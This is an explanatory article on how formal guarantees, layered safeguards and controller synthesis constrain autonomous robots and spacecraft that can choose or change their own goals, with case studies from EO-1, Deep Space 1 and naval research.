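# Guarantees on the behaviour of robots that choose their own goals

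## Robots that change their own goals, and what a guarantee can cover

An operator, the person who assigns a robot's mission and answers for it, gives the robot a goal. Most robots only look for a way to reach that goal. A goal-reasoning robot can also drop, postpone or replace it during the mission if it concludes that a different goal now matters more. Engineers want this ability in machines that work out of their operators' reach. It also makes those machines harder to predict, so researchers have looked for guarantees, meaning proofs or enforced rules that limit which goals a robot may adopt and how it may behave while pursuing them.

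Underwater vehicles are a common example. *Goal Reasoning* (2018), Aha's overview of his group's work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, explains that these vehicles can go for weeks without contact with a human operator and that their sonar gives them only a poor picture of their surroundings. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) describes such a vehicle measuring salinity when a surface ship that was not part of the plan appears nearby. An ordinary motion planner would keep the vehicle measuring and avoid a collision. But the vehicle cannot ask anyone what to do, and depending on the place, the mission and whose ship it is, it might do better to contact the ship, hide from it, or abandon the measurements and go home to report it.

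Steering around the ship is replanning, because the plan changes but the goal stays the same. Abandoning the measurements to report the ship is a change of goal, which Roberts and colleagues call "regoaling". In goal reasoning, an agent deliberates on its own goals and may add, drop, postpone or replace them during a mission.

The idea predates its name, and Aha traces it back several decades through work on planning, software agents and models of human cognition. He credits Michael Cox's 2007 design, which combined planning, execution and goal generation in one agent, as a direct inspiration. Workshops on the subject began in 2010. Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) wrote in *Goal Reasoning*, the collected papers of the third workshop, that no mature application yet existed, and five years later Aha still counted few. Much of the evidence still comes from simulation. For example, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila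 and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, tested their agent on simulated vehicles in two-dimensional grid worlds.

### How a robot arrives at a new goal

The simplest model of the process is goal-driven autonomy, a loop of four steps that runs while the robot carries out a plan. The planner supplies the plan and a list of expectations, which are the states the robot should observe after each action. Aha's group ran the loop on an Iver2, a small commercial underwater vehicle, in trials at the laboratory's Chesapeake Bay site. The vehicle had to reach a starting point, survey a region as if it were looking for mines, and return to its launch point. The researchers simulated a surface vessel crossing the area. The vessel always made engine noise, and in some runs it also emitted active sonar pings, which indicated that it was hunting the vehicle.

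In the first step, discrepancy detection, the robot looks for differences between what it observes and what the plan led it to expect. Here both the engine noise and the pings counted as discrepancies. The robot then generates an explanation, which in this case was that a vessel was in range, and that it was hostile if it was pinging. In the third step, goal formulation, the vehicle set no new goal for engine noise alone, but for a ping it set a high-priority goal of retreating to a "safe point". In the last step, goal management, the robot ranks its pending goals and gives the top one to the planner. When the pings stopped, the vehicle went back to its survey.

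The system responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and all six runs in the water. The results show the loop can run on a real vehicle with a small onboard computer. They are weaker evidence of how the system would handle events that nobody foresaw, because the researchers had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to a ping, the hostile vessel existed only in software, and the sea was calm.

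Goal-driven autonomy has no explicit place for the conditions attached to a goal, or for suspending a goal whose plan has failed. Roberts and colleagues proposed the goal lifecycle to fill this gap. It is a model in which a goal passes through stages from formulated to finished and gathers constraints on the way. At the start, every possible way of achieving the goal is still open. Each stage rules some of them out:

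- Formulate creates the goal and attaches its initial constraints.
- Select chooses the goal for active pursuit, once its prerequisites hold and the robot has the resources.
- Expand generates one or more ways to achieve it, usually plans, with expectations for each.
- Commit picks one of these.
- Dispatch sends the chosen plan for execution and sets the criteria for judging its progress.

From then on the robot monitors the execution. When something notable happens, the evaluate step determines whether the event helps or harms the goal. If it does neither, the plan continues. Otherwise the robot must resolve the problem, and some options disturb the mission much more than others. The robot can correct its picture of the world, repair the plan, or re-expand the goal, which means planning again from scratch. It can also defer the goal or replace it with a different one. Under the model, the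 robot can also drop a goal at any active stage. Repairing and re-expanding are forms of replanning. Only deferring, replacing or dropping a goal changes what the robot is trying to do.

Each of these steps is a decision point, and the model leaves open how the robot decides, so a designer can use a fixed rule at one step and elaborate deliberation at the next. Rizzo and colleagues chose fairly simple rules for a simulated boat that rescues tsunami survivors. The boat keeps its goals in a stack and always selects the top one. When it formulates a rescue goal, it goes down a short list of conditions and acts on the first that holds: if the boat is full, it delivers the survivors to base; if it knows where a survivor is, it fetches the closest; if passengers have fallen overboard, it searches for them; otherwise it surveys the coasts. Each goal also has a test for success and a test for impossibility,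 and the boat drops the goal when either is met. The boat changes goals often, but a person who reads the list knows every kind of goal it can formulate, which is already a modest form of guarantee.

### Constraints on a goal

Roberts and colleagues classify the constraints on a goal by origin and by strictness. Some constraints are given by whoever invoked the goal-reasoning process, such as a human operator or a supervising program, and the robot adds others as it refines the goal. A hard constraint must always hold, while a soft constraint should hold if possible. Either kind can concern time (finish by a certain hour), order (do one thing before another), a condition to maintain (stay at a certain depth), or resources, including the robot's own computing power.

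In their example, a vehicle travels from one point to another through a current. A corridor around the expected path is a soft constraint, and a larger box around the whole area is a hard one. The real current differs from the forecast, so the vehicle drifts out of the corridor and then towards the edge of the box. Leaving the corridor prompts the vehicle to decide what to do before it reaches that edge. It might ask for more time, or choose behaviours better suited to the current. It might also widen the corridor to match its actual drift, in which case it will ignore later deviations within the new bounds.

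This last option shows why the origin of a constraint matters for guarantees. A robot that may revise the constraints it added itself can turn off its own early warnings, and sometimes it should, because the forecast behind them was wrong. If it may also revise the operator's hard constraints, they guarantee nothing. A limit is verifiable only if the robot's goal reasoning cannot change it.

### The fully predictable robot

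Aha describes a limiting case in which the robot has nothing to reason about when choosing its goals. The designers supply a complete function *F* : *S* → *G*, where *S* is the set of all situations the robot can encounter and *G* is the set of goals. The robot only has to look up the goal for its current situation, so Aha calls goal reasoning in this case a "degenerate" retrieval task. Pinto makes the same point about behaviour in general in *An Open and Modular Architecture for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, arguing that if designers know the environment and the goals in advance, they can program the right policy, and the system needs no intelligence to follow it.

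Such a robot is at the predictable end of the trade-off between flexibility and predictability. An operator with a copy of the function could predict every change of goal, provided the robot identifies its situation correctly. But somebody has to write the function, and nobody can list every situation that might arise in an ocean with fishing nets, currents, mines and other people's ships, which is exactly the kind of setting where goal reasoning is of interest.

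Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The Chesapeake Bay vehicle is near the predictable end, because simple rules generated its goals and their priorities. Other designs score every available goal against general motives such as exploration, so an operator has to know the scores as well as the situation to predict what the robot will do. Any deterministic program maps its inputs to goals by some function, but with a more flexible program the operator can't read that function before the mission starts.

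### The vocabulary of guarantees

Even when nobody can predict the robot's choices, it may be possible to prove something about all of them. Such a proof starts from a specification, which is a precise statement, usually in logic, of the behaviour that the designers require or forbid. For example, a specification might require the survey vehicle to stay inside its operating area and return to its launch point.

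Staying inside the area is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, while returning to the launch point is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes a closely related distinction between invariant goals, which an agent must respect continuously, and transient goals, which it reaches and then sets aside. He points out that neither kind is enough alone. For example, a vehicle that never leaves the dock satisfies every safety property about collisions and boundaries but does not carry out its survey.

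The difference also affects what an observer can check. If the vehicle leaves its area, an observer can identify the moment it broke the rule. But a vehicle that has not yet returned may still do so, so if the mission has no end, an observer can never identify a moment of failure. Designers often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "Return within six hours" is a safety property because a vehicle that is still out after six hours has broken the rule.

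Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for such specifications. Its formulas describe sequences of states. "Always *p*", written □*p*, holds if *p* is true now and at every later moment, and "eventually *p*", written ◇*p*, holds if *p* is true now or at some later moment. The formula □(ping → ◇safe_point) combines the two to require that whenever the vehicle hears a ping, it reaches the safe point then or later. The original logic deals with infinite sequences, but *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant for finite ones, which suits missions that end.

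Given a specification, there are three main ways to make a robot satisfy it, or to find out that it does not.

Model checking automatically and exhaustively searches a finite model for violations of the specification. For the survey vehicle, the model might contain its possible positions on a coarse grid, its battery levels, its current goal and whether a ping is present. The model checker explores every sequence of states the model allows. If it finds one in which the vehicle leaves its area during a retreat, it returns that sequence as a counterexample, so the designers can see what went wrong.

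In reactive synthesis, the designers write only the specification, and an algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies it against every allowed behaviour of the environment. The algorithm treats the task as a game in which the environment controls whether a ship appears and pings, and the vehicle chooses where to go. A winning strategy is a rule that picks the vehicle's next move from what has happened so far and satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. If no such strategy exists, the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealizable. For the finite variant of LTL, the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, although De Giacomo and colleagues note that the blow-up responsible for this is rare in practice. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*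 and found a noticeable increase in synthesis.

Finally, a run-time monitor is a component that watches the robot in operation and intervenes when the robot is about to break a stated condition. For example, it might turn the survey vehicle back shortly before the edge of its area. How early it acts depends on how far it looks ahead. *R-HTN* (2026), which describes a planner with built-in directives, distinguishes an immediate violation (the agent is in a forbidden zone) from a projected one (its next few actions will take it there). In the projected case, the agent can still try to repair its plan so that it avoids the zone and achieves the user's goal.

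These methods were not designed for changing goals, and a goal that arrives halfway through a mission is a particular problem for synthesis. Suppose the vehicle has surveyed half its region when it gains a second goal, visiting the safe point. Its existing controller does not cover the new goal, and a controller built from scratch for both goals would start the survey again. De Giacomo and colleagues solve this by building an automaton for each goal, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts it if the goal has been met. They advance the original goal's automaton through the events so far, combine it with the new goal's automaton, and solve the resulting game. This gives either a strategy that satisfies both goals or a proof that none exists.

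If a new goal conflicts with an old one, someone has to decide whether to refuse the new goal or give up the old one. De Giacomo and colleagues leave that decision to future work. Their algorithm can detect the conflict, but the robot needs some other basis for choosing which goal to keep.

### Guarantees on goal choice and on execution

A proof or enforced rule can cover which goals the robot adopts or how it behaves while pursuing a goal it has already chosen. The first is a guarantee on goal choice, for example that the vehicle never adopts the goal of retreating unless it has detected a ping. The second is a guarantee on execution, for example that the vehicle never leaves its operating area, whatever it is doing. Both examples are safety properties that a model checker could verify, but the first concerns the robot's internal record of its goals and the second concerns its movements.

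Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the survey vehicle detects pings from a friendly ship mapping the seabed, misclassifies the ship as hostile, and retreats to the safe point, where it circles for the rest of the day. Every guarantee on execution holds, because the vehicle stays inside its area, keeps its depth and hits nothing. But it chose the wrong goal, and it doesn't find the mines it should have found. Now suppose the ship really is hostile. Retreat is the right goal and the rules permit it, but the vehicle takes the shortest route to the safe point, runs into a fishing net and is lost, even though the guarantee on goal choice holds.

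A guarantee on how a robot carries out its goals is easily mistaken for a guarantee on which goals it chooses. When Aha writes that the Naval Research Laboratory's synthesized controllers carry guarantees, he means guarantees on the execution of goals that a separate component has chosen. In the same article, he calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and asks how to ensure that a robot's changes of goal remain consistent with what its operator intended. This is the harder problem because an operator's intent, unlike a boundary on a map, is hard to write as a formula, and a rule about permitted goals captures only the part of that intent that somebody managed to write down.

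The two guarantees can also conflict. In one of the 2013 workshop papers, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated car that hits a patch of ice while turning a corner. The ordinary controller keeps following its route, turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. A second version of the car detects the loss of traction, suspends the route goal and prioritises its background safety goals. It steers in the direction of the skid and brakes, misses the turn, stops safely, and then plans a new route to the same destination. The route goal was sound, but the car could avoid the crash only by suspending it. A strict rule against abandoning the operator's goal would have made the car more predictable, but it would also have caused the crash.

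### What every guarantee assumes

All of these guarantees are conditional. A model checker proves a statement about a model, and the proof applies to the robot only as far as the model is accurate. The car's model of braking and steering was accurate enough until the car reached the icy corner. A proof about stopping distances based on that model would have been valid, but it would have been no use there because the model didn't match how the car behaved on ice.

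The robot also acts on sensor data, which may be wrong. In practice, "ping" in a formula stands for the output of software that sorts sounds into engine noise and pings. If the software mislabels a sound, the vehicle can follow its specification and still do the wrong thing. Checking the goal rules will not uncover this error, because the rules are correct.

Guarantees also depend on assumptions about the environment. The guarantee for a synthesized controller has the form "if the environment behaves in this way, the robot will behave in that way", so it doesn't apply when the environment behaves differently. Some such assumption is unavoidable. For example, the Iver2 has a top speed of about two metres per second, so no controller can keep it inside its area in a current much faster than that. Any proof that it stays there has to assume a weaker current.

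Engineers can treat a failed assumption as a rare exception for most machines, but less easily for goal-reasoning robots. These robots reconsider their goals mainly when the world has departed from their expectations, which is also when the assumptions behind a proof are most likely to be false. Discrepancy detection, in which a robot compares its observations with its expectations, helps somewhat, but it catches only failures that the expectations cover and that exceed a certain tolerance. Aha's group set wide tolerances in the Chesapeake Bay trials so that noisy readings would not trigger false alarms, but a wide tolerance also lets a slow, real drift go further before the robot detects it.

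## The EO-1 satellite: self-chosen observations checked at every layer

From 2004 to 2017, software that could choose some of its own goals ran NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite launched in November 2000 to test new cameras. After the satellite completed its primary mission, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and its partners used it for the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), a program that analysed the satellite's images on board. When the program detected an eruption, a flood or a change in ice cover, it could set a goal of taking more images and rearrange the schedule to fit them in, without waiting for instructions from the ground.

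*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) reports that a satellite in this kind of orbit typically has eight ten-minute chances a day to communicate with the ground. Between them it has to operate unsupervised, and the EO-1 mission had cost more than $100 million, so the team tried to enforce every known operating constraint in more than one place. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) defines safety as the health and continued operation of the spacecraft, so a satellite that photographs the wrong volcano still counts as safe.

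### From an image to a new goal

Operators gave ASE a list of targets to monitor. In Chien and colleagues' example, one target is Mount Etna, which the satellite photographs with Hyperion, an instrument that records 220 bands of visible and infrared light. The onboard processor is too slow to analyse all the data, so the software reads back only 12 bands of a strip about 30 kilometres long. An algorithm searches the strip for the infrared signature of fresh lava and produces a score. If it finds new activity, the software generates a goal to keep monitoring the volcano. Otherwise the satellite does not send the image to Earth. According to JPL's project page, a negative result also leads to a new goal to image the next target on the list.

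The other detectors worked similarly. To detect floods, the software compared its counts of land and water pixels with those from an earlier image, and a positive result could produce a goal to image neighbouring areas on later orbits. For lakes and sea ice, it calculated how much of the surface had frozen.

Only this layer evaluates whether an observation is worth making, and people set its limits in advance. For example, in a test at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, the software could request more images only if its result exceeded a threshold chosen by mission scientists. In these examples, the goals it generates are always further observations of the same site, the surrounding area or the next target. Someone who knows the target list, the detectors and the thresholds knows what kinds of image the satellite might request, but can't predict when it will request one.

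The layers below check whether the satellite can carry out the observation safely. If the lava detector mistook a hot factory for an eruption, these layers would accept the goal, and the satellite would take a harmless but useless picture.

### Checks by the planner, the executive and the flight software

The new goal goes to the planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). CASPER models the satellite's states, such as instrument modes, and its resources, such as power and recorder memory. It adds the Etna observation to the schedule, predicts how states and resources will change, and looks for constraint violations, called conflicts. For example, the Etna image and another observation might together need more power than the satellite has at that moment. CASPER picks a conflict, tries a repair such as moving or deleting an activity, and rechecks the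 schedule, repeating these steps until no conflicts remain. It can therefore drop a goal that doesn't fit, whether the goal came from the ground or from the science software.

CASPER planned only about six hours ahead in detail, because planning a full week that way would have taken about 224 megabytes of memory and it had 32. It planned later observations more abstractly, without working out how all of their commands would interact.

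The executive, a system called Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), turns each planned activity into commands. Before sending a command, SCL checks that the spacecraft is in the required state and has enough power and battery charge. Afterwards it checks that the command arrived and, later, that the command had the expected effect. If a check fails, SCL can delay or retry the command, and CASPER can replan if the command still fails. SCL works on a scale of seconds and uses the latest measurements, so it can stop an action that looked safe in the plan but no longer is. For example, the image recorder can hold at most 63 files, so SCL checks that there is room for the new ones before recording starts.

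Finally, the commands reach the satellite's original flight software, which runs on a separate processor and treats them the same as commands from the ground. Its fault protection rejects any command that would endanger the spacecraft. If the spacecraft is already in danger, the fault protection switches it to a safe mode and leaves it there for the ground team to assess. Operators can also cut ASE off from the flight software.

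Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, list the safeguards against two of the hazards:

| Level | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument points at the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check that each "on" command has an "off" command soon enough after it | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
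| CASPER | Plan the "on" and "off" commands together, within the time limit | Plan manoeuvres only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and turn it off if it exceeds the limit | Block manoeuvres while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Switch to safe mode if the covers are open near the sun |

These layers are less independent than they appear in the table. The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which keeps the two consistent but also copies any mistake in the model. In an example printed in Cichy and colleagues' paper, Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration according to the comments, but both CASPER's constraint and the generated check require the value "closed". This may only be a slip in the paper, but on the satellite such an error would have passed through both layers, and only the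 flight software and the ground team could have caught it.

### Where the constraints came from

The team started from EO-1's operating documents, which state, for instance, that Hyperion may stay on for at most 19 minutes. They then had CASPER generate command sequences for past observations and compared these with the sequences the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. The team also fed recorded satellite data back into the software to check whether the commands had the effects the models predicted. Engineers and operators with three years' experience of flying EO-1 reviewed the results.

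In the hazard analysis that followed, experts on each subsystem, such as navigation, power and the recorder, studied the commands that ASE could issue and listed the ways it might harm the spacecraft. For each hazard, they considered safeguards at all four levels in the table, and according to Tran and colleagues, the team implemented every safeguard that took a reasonable effort. If the experts overlooked a hazard, the satellite had to rely on its original fault protection, which might not cover it.

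Testing every situation was impossible. Cichy and colleagues calculate that even two values for each parameter would give 2³⁶ combinations, or more than 68 billion test cases, each taking a few hours to run. Instead, the team started from a typical mission and varied its parameters, sometimes to extreme values. They simulated more than six years of operations in the first six months of testing. A separate "safety monitor", whose developers did not use the CASPER or SCL models, checked the resulting commands for violations. It could catch mistakes that the two models shared, though it tested for the same hazards that the experts had listed.

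The guarantee on EO-1 therefore consists of enforced rules, and the evidence for it comes from reviews and tests rather than from model checking.

### What happened in orbit

The team gave the software control in stages. In July 2003 the satellite executed plans that CASPER had produced on the ground. In January 2004 ASE made its first science observation, and in April it analysed an image and requested a follow-up for the first time. It became the primary operations system that November (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006, *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*). According to NASA's 2019 poster *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, ASE issued about three million commands. The planning software, part of which ran on the ground, controlled everything except changes of orbit.

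By the time NASA retired the satellite in spring 2017, it had taken 67,104 images, but few of them came from goals it had generated itself. JPL counts 1,470 onboard science scenarios and 257 "positive triggers", which are presumably the cases in which the software detected what it was searching for. The triggers amount to about one in six scenarios and less than 0.4% of the number of images. Automatic requests from a network of other satellites and ground sensors produced another 5,971 images. EO-1 therefore provides a lot of evidence about software that carries out plans without supervision, but much less about software that chooses its own goals. It was also not especially quick, taking about an hour to analyse an image and respond (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2015).

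Tran and colleagues describe four faults from the first year or so. They say faults usually came from errors in the models of the spacecraft. By their account, testing had missed many of these errors because the team had no accurate replica of EO-1 and the team's simulators were based on wrong assumptions.

In July 2004, SCL did not start a scheduled transmission of images because the transmitter's voltage and current were not at the required level. This condition was an error in the model. It could not be met beforehand because the readings are valid only once the transmitter is on. The ground replica had no transmitter, and its simulated readings always showed the "on" values. Operators started the transmission by hand. SCL also blocked the next command, which would have erased the images from the recorder, because that command depended on the planned transmission having succeeded.

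The fault of January 2005 is more interesting for goal reasoning, because the software dropped a goal that people had given it. Operators had manually turned the transmitter on for an unscheduled contact. The next planned contact also began by turning the transmitter on, which CASPER's model allowed only if the transmitter was off. CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting the planned contact. The operators turned the transmitter off a little later, but CASPER did not restore the contact because adding one so close to its start time was too risky. The spacecraft was never in danger, but it missed a planned contact with its operators, and no rule prevented the planner from deleting it.

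The other two faults were false alarms. In April 2004 a bug in the flight software's clock code made it look as if an image-processing step had failed. CASPER had already committed to the next analysis, but SCL blocked it, and CASPER removed a later analysis from the schedule. In February 2005 an overloaded processor delayed the report that an instrument cover had closed, and SCL sent the close command again.

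In all four cases, the software did too little or repeated a harmless command. The team wanted it to fail this way because they had decided they could tolerate a missed image but not damage to the spacecraft. But none of the cases involved a dangerous command, so they are not evidence that the layers would have stopped one. Strict constraints can also cause problems. The team fixed both transmitter problems by deleting the constraint that had caused them, after judging in the January case that this posed no risk.

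### The Remote Agent and its deadlock

NASA had already tried a more formal method on an earlier spacecraft, Deep Space 1. In May 1999, the Remote Agent, a program with a planner, an executive and a component for diagnosing faults, took control of the probe. Operators told it which goals to achieve in a given period, and it worked out how (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). The Remote Agent had less freedom than ASE. Its planner could reject a low-priority goal that it could not achieve, but the program did not analyse science images to find new goals.

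Two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center applied a model checker called SPIN to the part of the executive that managed locks. A task that needs the camera on, for example, locks that property so that no other task can turn the camera off. The researchers checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked property fails, the executive must eventually stop every task that depends on it. They wrote the second requirement in linear temporal logic as □(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed). *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks, and checking the model took about a week.

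The check uncovered five errors. One only wasted effort. The other four could occur when tasks interrupted each other at an unlucky moment. In one of these, a background process compares the locks with the state of the spacecraft, looks for new events, and then sleeps until something changes. If an event arrives after the process has looked but before it is asleep, it sleeps without handling the event. The researchers suggested combining looking for events and going to sleep into a single step that no other task could interrupt.

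The same kind of error stopped the Remote Agent in flight. SpaceDaily (1999) reported that it took control on 17 May and failed to shut down the ion engine as planned the next morning. Two tasks in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could supply. One had missed its event between checking for it and starting to wait. More than 300 hours of testing on a replica of the flight system had never produced the deadlock, because it depended on very precise timing.

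The 1997 model check did not cover the faulty code, which programmers wrote later in a different part of the executive. Nobody extended the check to the new code. Havelund and colleagues say they aimed to evaluate the method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole program.

After the flight, they tested whether model checking could have found the error. Over a weekend, one group picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code without knowing where the fault was, and another group modelled part of it. The model checker found the deadlock. The test was not completely blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, that recognition is a good reason for teams to search new code for errors they have already found elsewhere.

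Verifying one component gives an operator no assurance about the code beside it, even if the same team wrote both. The verification itself also had a weakness, because the researchers simplified the code by hand without proving that the simpler model preserved the code's errors. Every error they found in the model was a real error in the code, but if they had found none, the code could still have contained some.

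Deep Space 1 itself remained healthy. A single command, from the ground or from the onboard fault protection, could switch the Remote Agent off, and the ground team sent it that afternoon. By then the experiment had met 70% of its objectives, and a new six-hour run met the rest later that week. The team had written a fix for the deadlock, but the mission declined to install it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

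### Target selection on newer spacecraft

More recent missions also let software choose targets within limits scientists set. I-Connect007's *A.I. Will Prepare Robots for the Unknown* describes AEGIS, a program that picks rocks for the Curiosity rover's laser without waiting for scientists on Earth. The targets must meet the science team's parameters, much as a follow-up image from EO-1 had to pass a threshold.

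JPL's Dynamic Targeting project aims to have satellites recognise something like a forest fire and point their sensors at it. *Orbital Recon* (2025) reports on its first flight test, in which the satellite had to avoid imaging clouds. The search for fires is still to come. Skipping a cloudy view is a much smaller decision than adding a new target, and a mistake would mean missing a good picture at most.

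In December 2025, the Perseverance rover on Mars made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, that were planned by a generative AI model instead of the human planners who normally do this work. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the team gave Anthropic's Claude models orbital images and data on the slope of the terrain. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a route with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions.

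The model planned routes but did not choose the mission's goals. Neither JPL nor Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* credits it with deciding where the rover should go or what it should study there. It planned the routes on Earth before the drives, where people could check its work. JPL ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. Engineers reviewed the route and, by Anthropic's account, made only minor changes. In one place, they used ground-level pictures that the model had not seen to adjust the path between two areas of sand ripples. On Mars, the rover's own navigation system can steer around obstacles between waypoints.

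EO-1 had no such review between a new goal and its execution. The software could find lava, request another image and take it before anyone on the ground knew, so people had to make all their judgements beforehand, when they set the thresholds and constraints.

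## The Situated Decision Process: controllers built from a logical specification

EO-1's engineers wrote its safety rules by hand and looked for mistakes through reviews and tests. The Situated Decision Process (SDP), from Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory, directs teams of robots in disaster relief and instead uses an algorithm to build each vehicle's controller from a specification in linear temporal logic (LTL). A goal-reasoning program chooses the team's goals, and the vehicles follow their controllers. This method of building controllers, called reactive synthesis, guarantees that each one meets its specification in every situation the specification allows, including untested ones.

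Aha explains that after a natural disaster, a mixed team of aircraft and ground vehicles could survey the area, find survivors and usable routes, locate important people and relay communications. Directing such a team by hand is difficult because someone has to turn each command into actions for suitable vehicles, the team has to keep its operator informed, and the vehicles have to react when conditions change. The vehicles may also need a new goal if the current one can no longer be achieved.

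### From the operator's command to the vehicle

The SDP controls the whole team centrally, from a forward operating base. A command passes through four components:

- The Mission Manager receives the operator's goals and their constraints. It takes each goal through the goal lifecycle. Once it has committed to a plan, it turns the plan into a schedule of commands.
- The Coordination Manager interprets the schedule and passes on the commands that apply.
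- The Team Executive assigns each command to a vehicle.
- The vehicle uses the command as an input to its finite-state automaton, a controller with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them.

Suppose the operator wants the team to find a local official who may be at the airport. The Mission Manager might select the goal of surveying the airport, plan a search with one aircraft, and schedule it. The aircraft's automaton then determines from moment to moment whether the aircraft searches, flies home or does something else. The vehicles report back, so the Mission Manager can revise the goal if the search goes badly.

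The Mission Manager is the only component that reasons about goals. It draws on a network of goals written by an expert in disaster relief, which limits what it can choose, but the synthesis algorithm does not check its choices. The logical guarantee applies to the automaton at the other end of the chain of components.

### Templates for plays

The SDP generates automata from templates, which avoids writing one by hand for every task, a process Aha notes would be tedious and error-prone. Its designers call this play-calling, after the way a coach in team sports calls a play by name and the players know what to do. Each play corresponds to an LTL formula with blanks. To call a survey, the system fills in the region and the relevant sensors, and the synthesis manager builds the automaton.

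The template specifies where the vehicle may carry out each behaviour. For example, it may search only inside the search region. The template also lists two kinds of sensor. One kind, the mission sensor, makes the vehicle switch behaviours when it detects a notable event. For instance, a camera that recognises the official might switch an aircraft from searching to circling.

Health sensors report whether the vehicle meets the conditions for pursuing its goal, such as having enough fuel to reach the goal's location. If one of these conditions fails, the automaton starts a contingency behaviour. Some of these behaviours put the vehicle in a safe state, such as by landing an aircraft, while others deal with the cause, such as by sending the vehicle back to base to refuel.

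When a contingency such as low fuel makes the vehicle stop surveying and head home, the automaton is applying a rule that the designers chose in advance. The vehicle appears to change its goal, but it does not deliberate about what to do.

### The specification

The SDP's formulas belong to a fragment of LTL called general reactivity 1, or GR(1). Every formula in this fragment has the same overall form:

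φₑ → φₛ

Here φₑ describes how the environment is assumed to behave, φₛ describes how the vehicle must behave, and the arrow means "implies". The environment includes everything the controller senses but does not choose, even the vehicle's own fuel reading. Each side has three parts: an initial condition, constraints on the transition from one step to the next, and conditions that must hold infinitely often.

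In a simple example, a small drone surveys one region and refuels at its base. It has one health sensor, *low*, which is true when the drone has only enough fuel to fly home. The drone is always either at *base* or in the *survey* region, and one step of the model is long enough to fly between them. At each step, the drone first receives a fuel reading and then moves or stays.

The specification needs one new operator, "next", written ○. The formula ○*p* means that *p* holds at the next step. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or".

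| Part | Environment assumptions | Drone guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | ¬low | base |
| Transition constraints | □((base ∧ ¬low) → ○¬low) | □(○low → ○base) |
| Infinitely often | □◇(¬base ∨ ¬low) | □◇survey |

The environment assumptions are that the drone starts with enough fuel, that it does not lose fuel while at base, and that if it keeps waiting there, its fuel reading eventually recovers. The last assumption sets no time limit, so refuelling may take one step or a hundred.

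The drone starts at base. Whenever a low reading arrives, the drone must be at base by the end of that step, which is the return-to-base contingency. It must also visit the survey region infinitely often, so it can't stay at base forever.

"Infinitely often" suits a patrol better than a task that ends. For a survey that ends, a designer can add a flag that becomes true when the survey is complete and stays true, and require the flag to be true infinitely often.

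### Synthesis as a game

To build the automaton, the algorithm looks for a winning strategy for the drone in its game against the environment. In each round, the environment picks a fuel reading that its transition constraints allow, and the drone responds with a move that its own constraints allow. The drone wins if it satisfies its guarantees or if the environment breaks an assumption.

The drone's position and its fuel reading together give four possible states. The return rule forbids being in the survey region with a low reading, which leaves three. The algorithm works backwards from the state it wants the drone to keep reaching, which is surveying with enough fuel:

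- From base with enough fuel, the drone can reach it in one step. The environment has to show another good reading, and the drone flies to the region.
- From base with a low reading, the drone waits. If the environment ever shows a good reading, the drone flies out. If it never does, it breaks the refuelling assumption and loses the game.
- From the survey region with enough fuel, the drone stays as long as the reading is good. If the reading becomes low, it returns to base, and from there it can get back to the region as before.

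The drone can therefore win from all three states. Recording its winning move for each possible reading gives the automaton:

| Current state | Next reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ready: at base with enough fuel | Not low | Survey |
| Ready: at base with enough fuel | Low | None (the assumptions rule this out) |
| Survey: in the region with enough fuel | Not low | Survey |
| Survey: in the region with enough fuel | Low | Refuel |
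| Refuel: at base with low fuel | Not low | Survey |
| Refuel: at base with low fuel | Low | Refuel |

A competent programmer could have written this table in a few minutes. The method is more useful when a vehicle has many regions, sensors and contingencies, because the algorithm considers every combination and a person can easily overlook one.

Synthesis from GR(1), a restricted form of LTL, avoids the doubly exponential running times of synthesis from LTL in general. Aha describes its running time as quadratic in the number of goals, so twice as many goals would take roughly four times as long. He still calls synthesis intractable for large robot teams.

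The laboratory's implementation chooses each vehicle's mission before synthesis, which shortens the specification and avoids one large game shared by all the vehicles. A vehicle with ten regions and five yes-or-no sensors has up to 10 × 2⁵ = 320 states. If four such vehicles share one game, every combination of their states counts separately, so the game has up to 320⁴ states, which is more than ten billion. Four separate games have at most 1,280 states in total.

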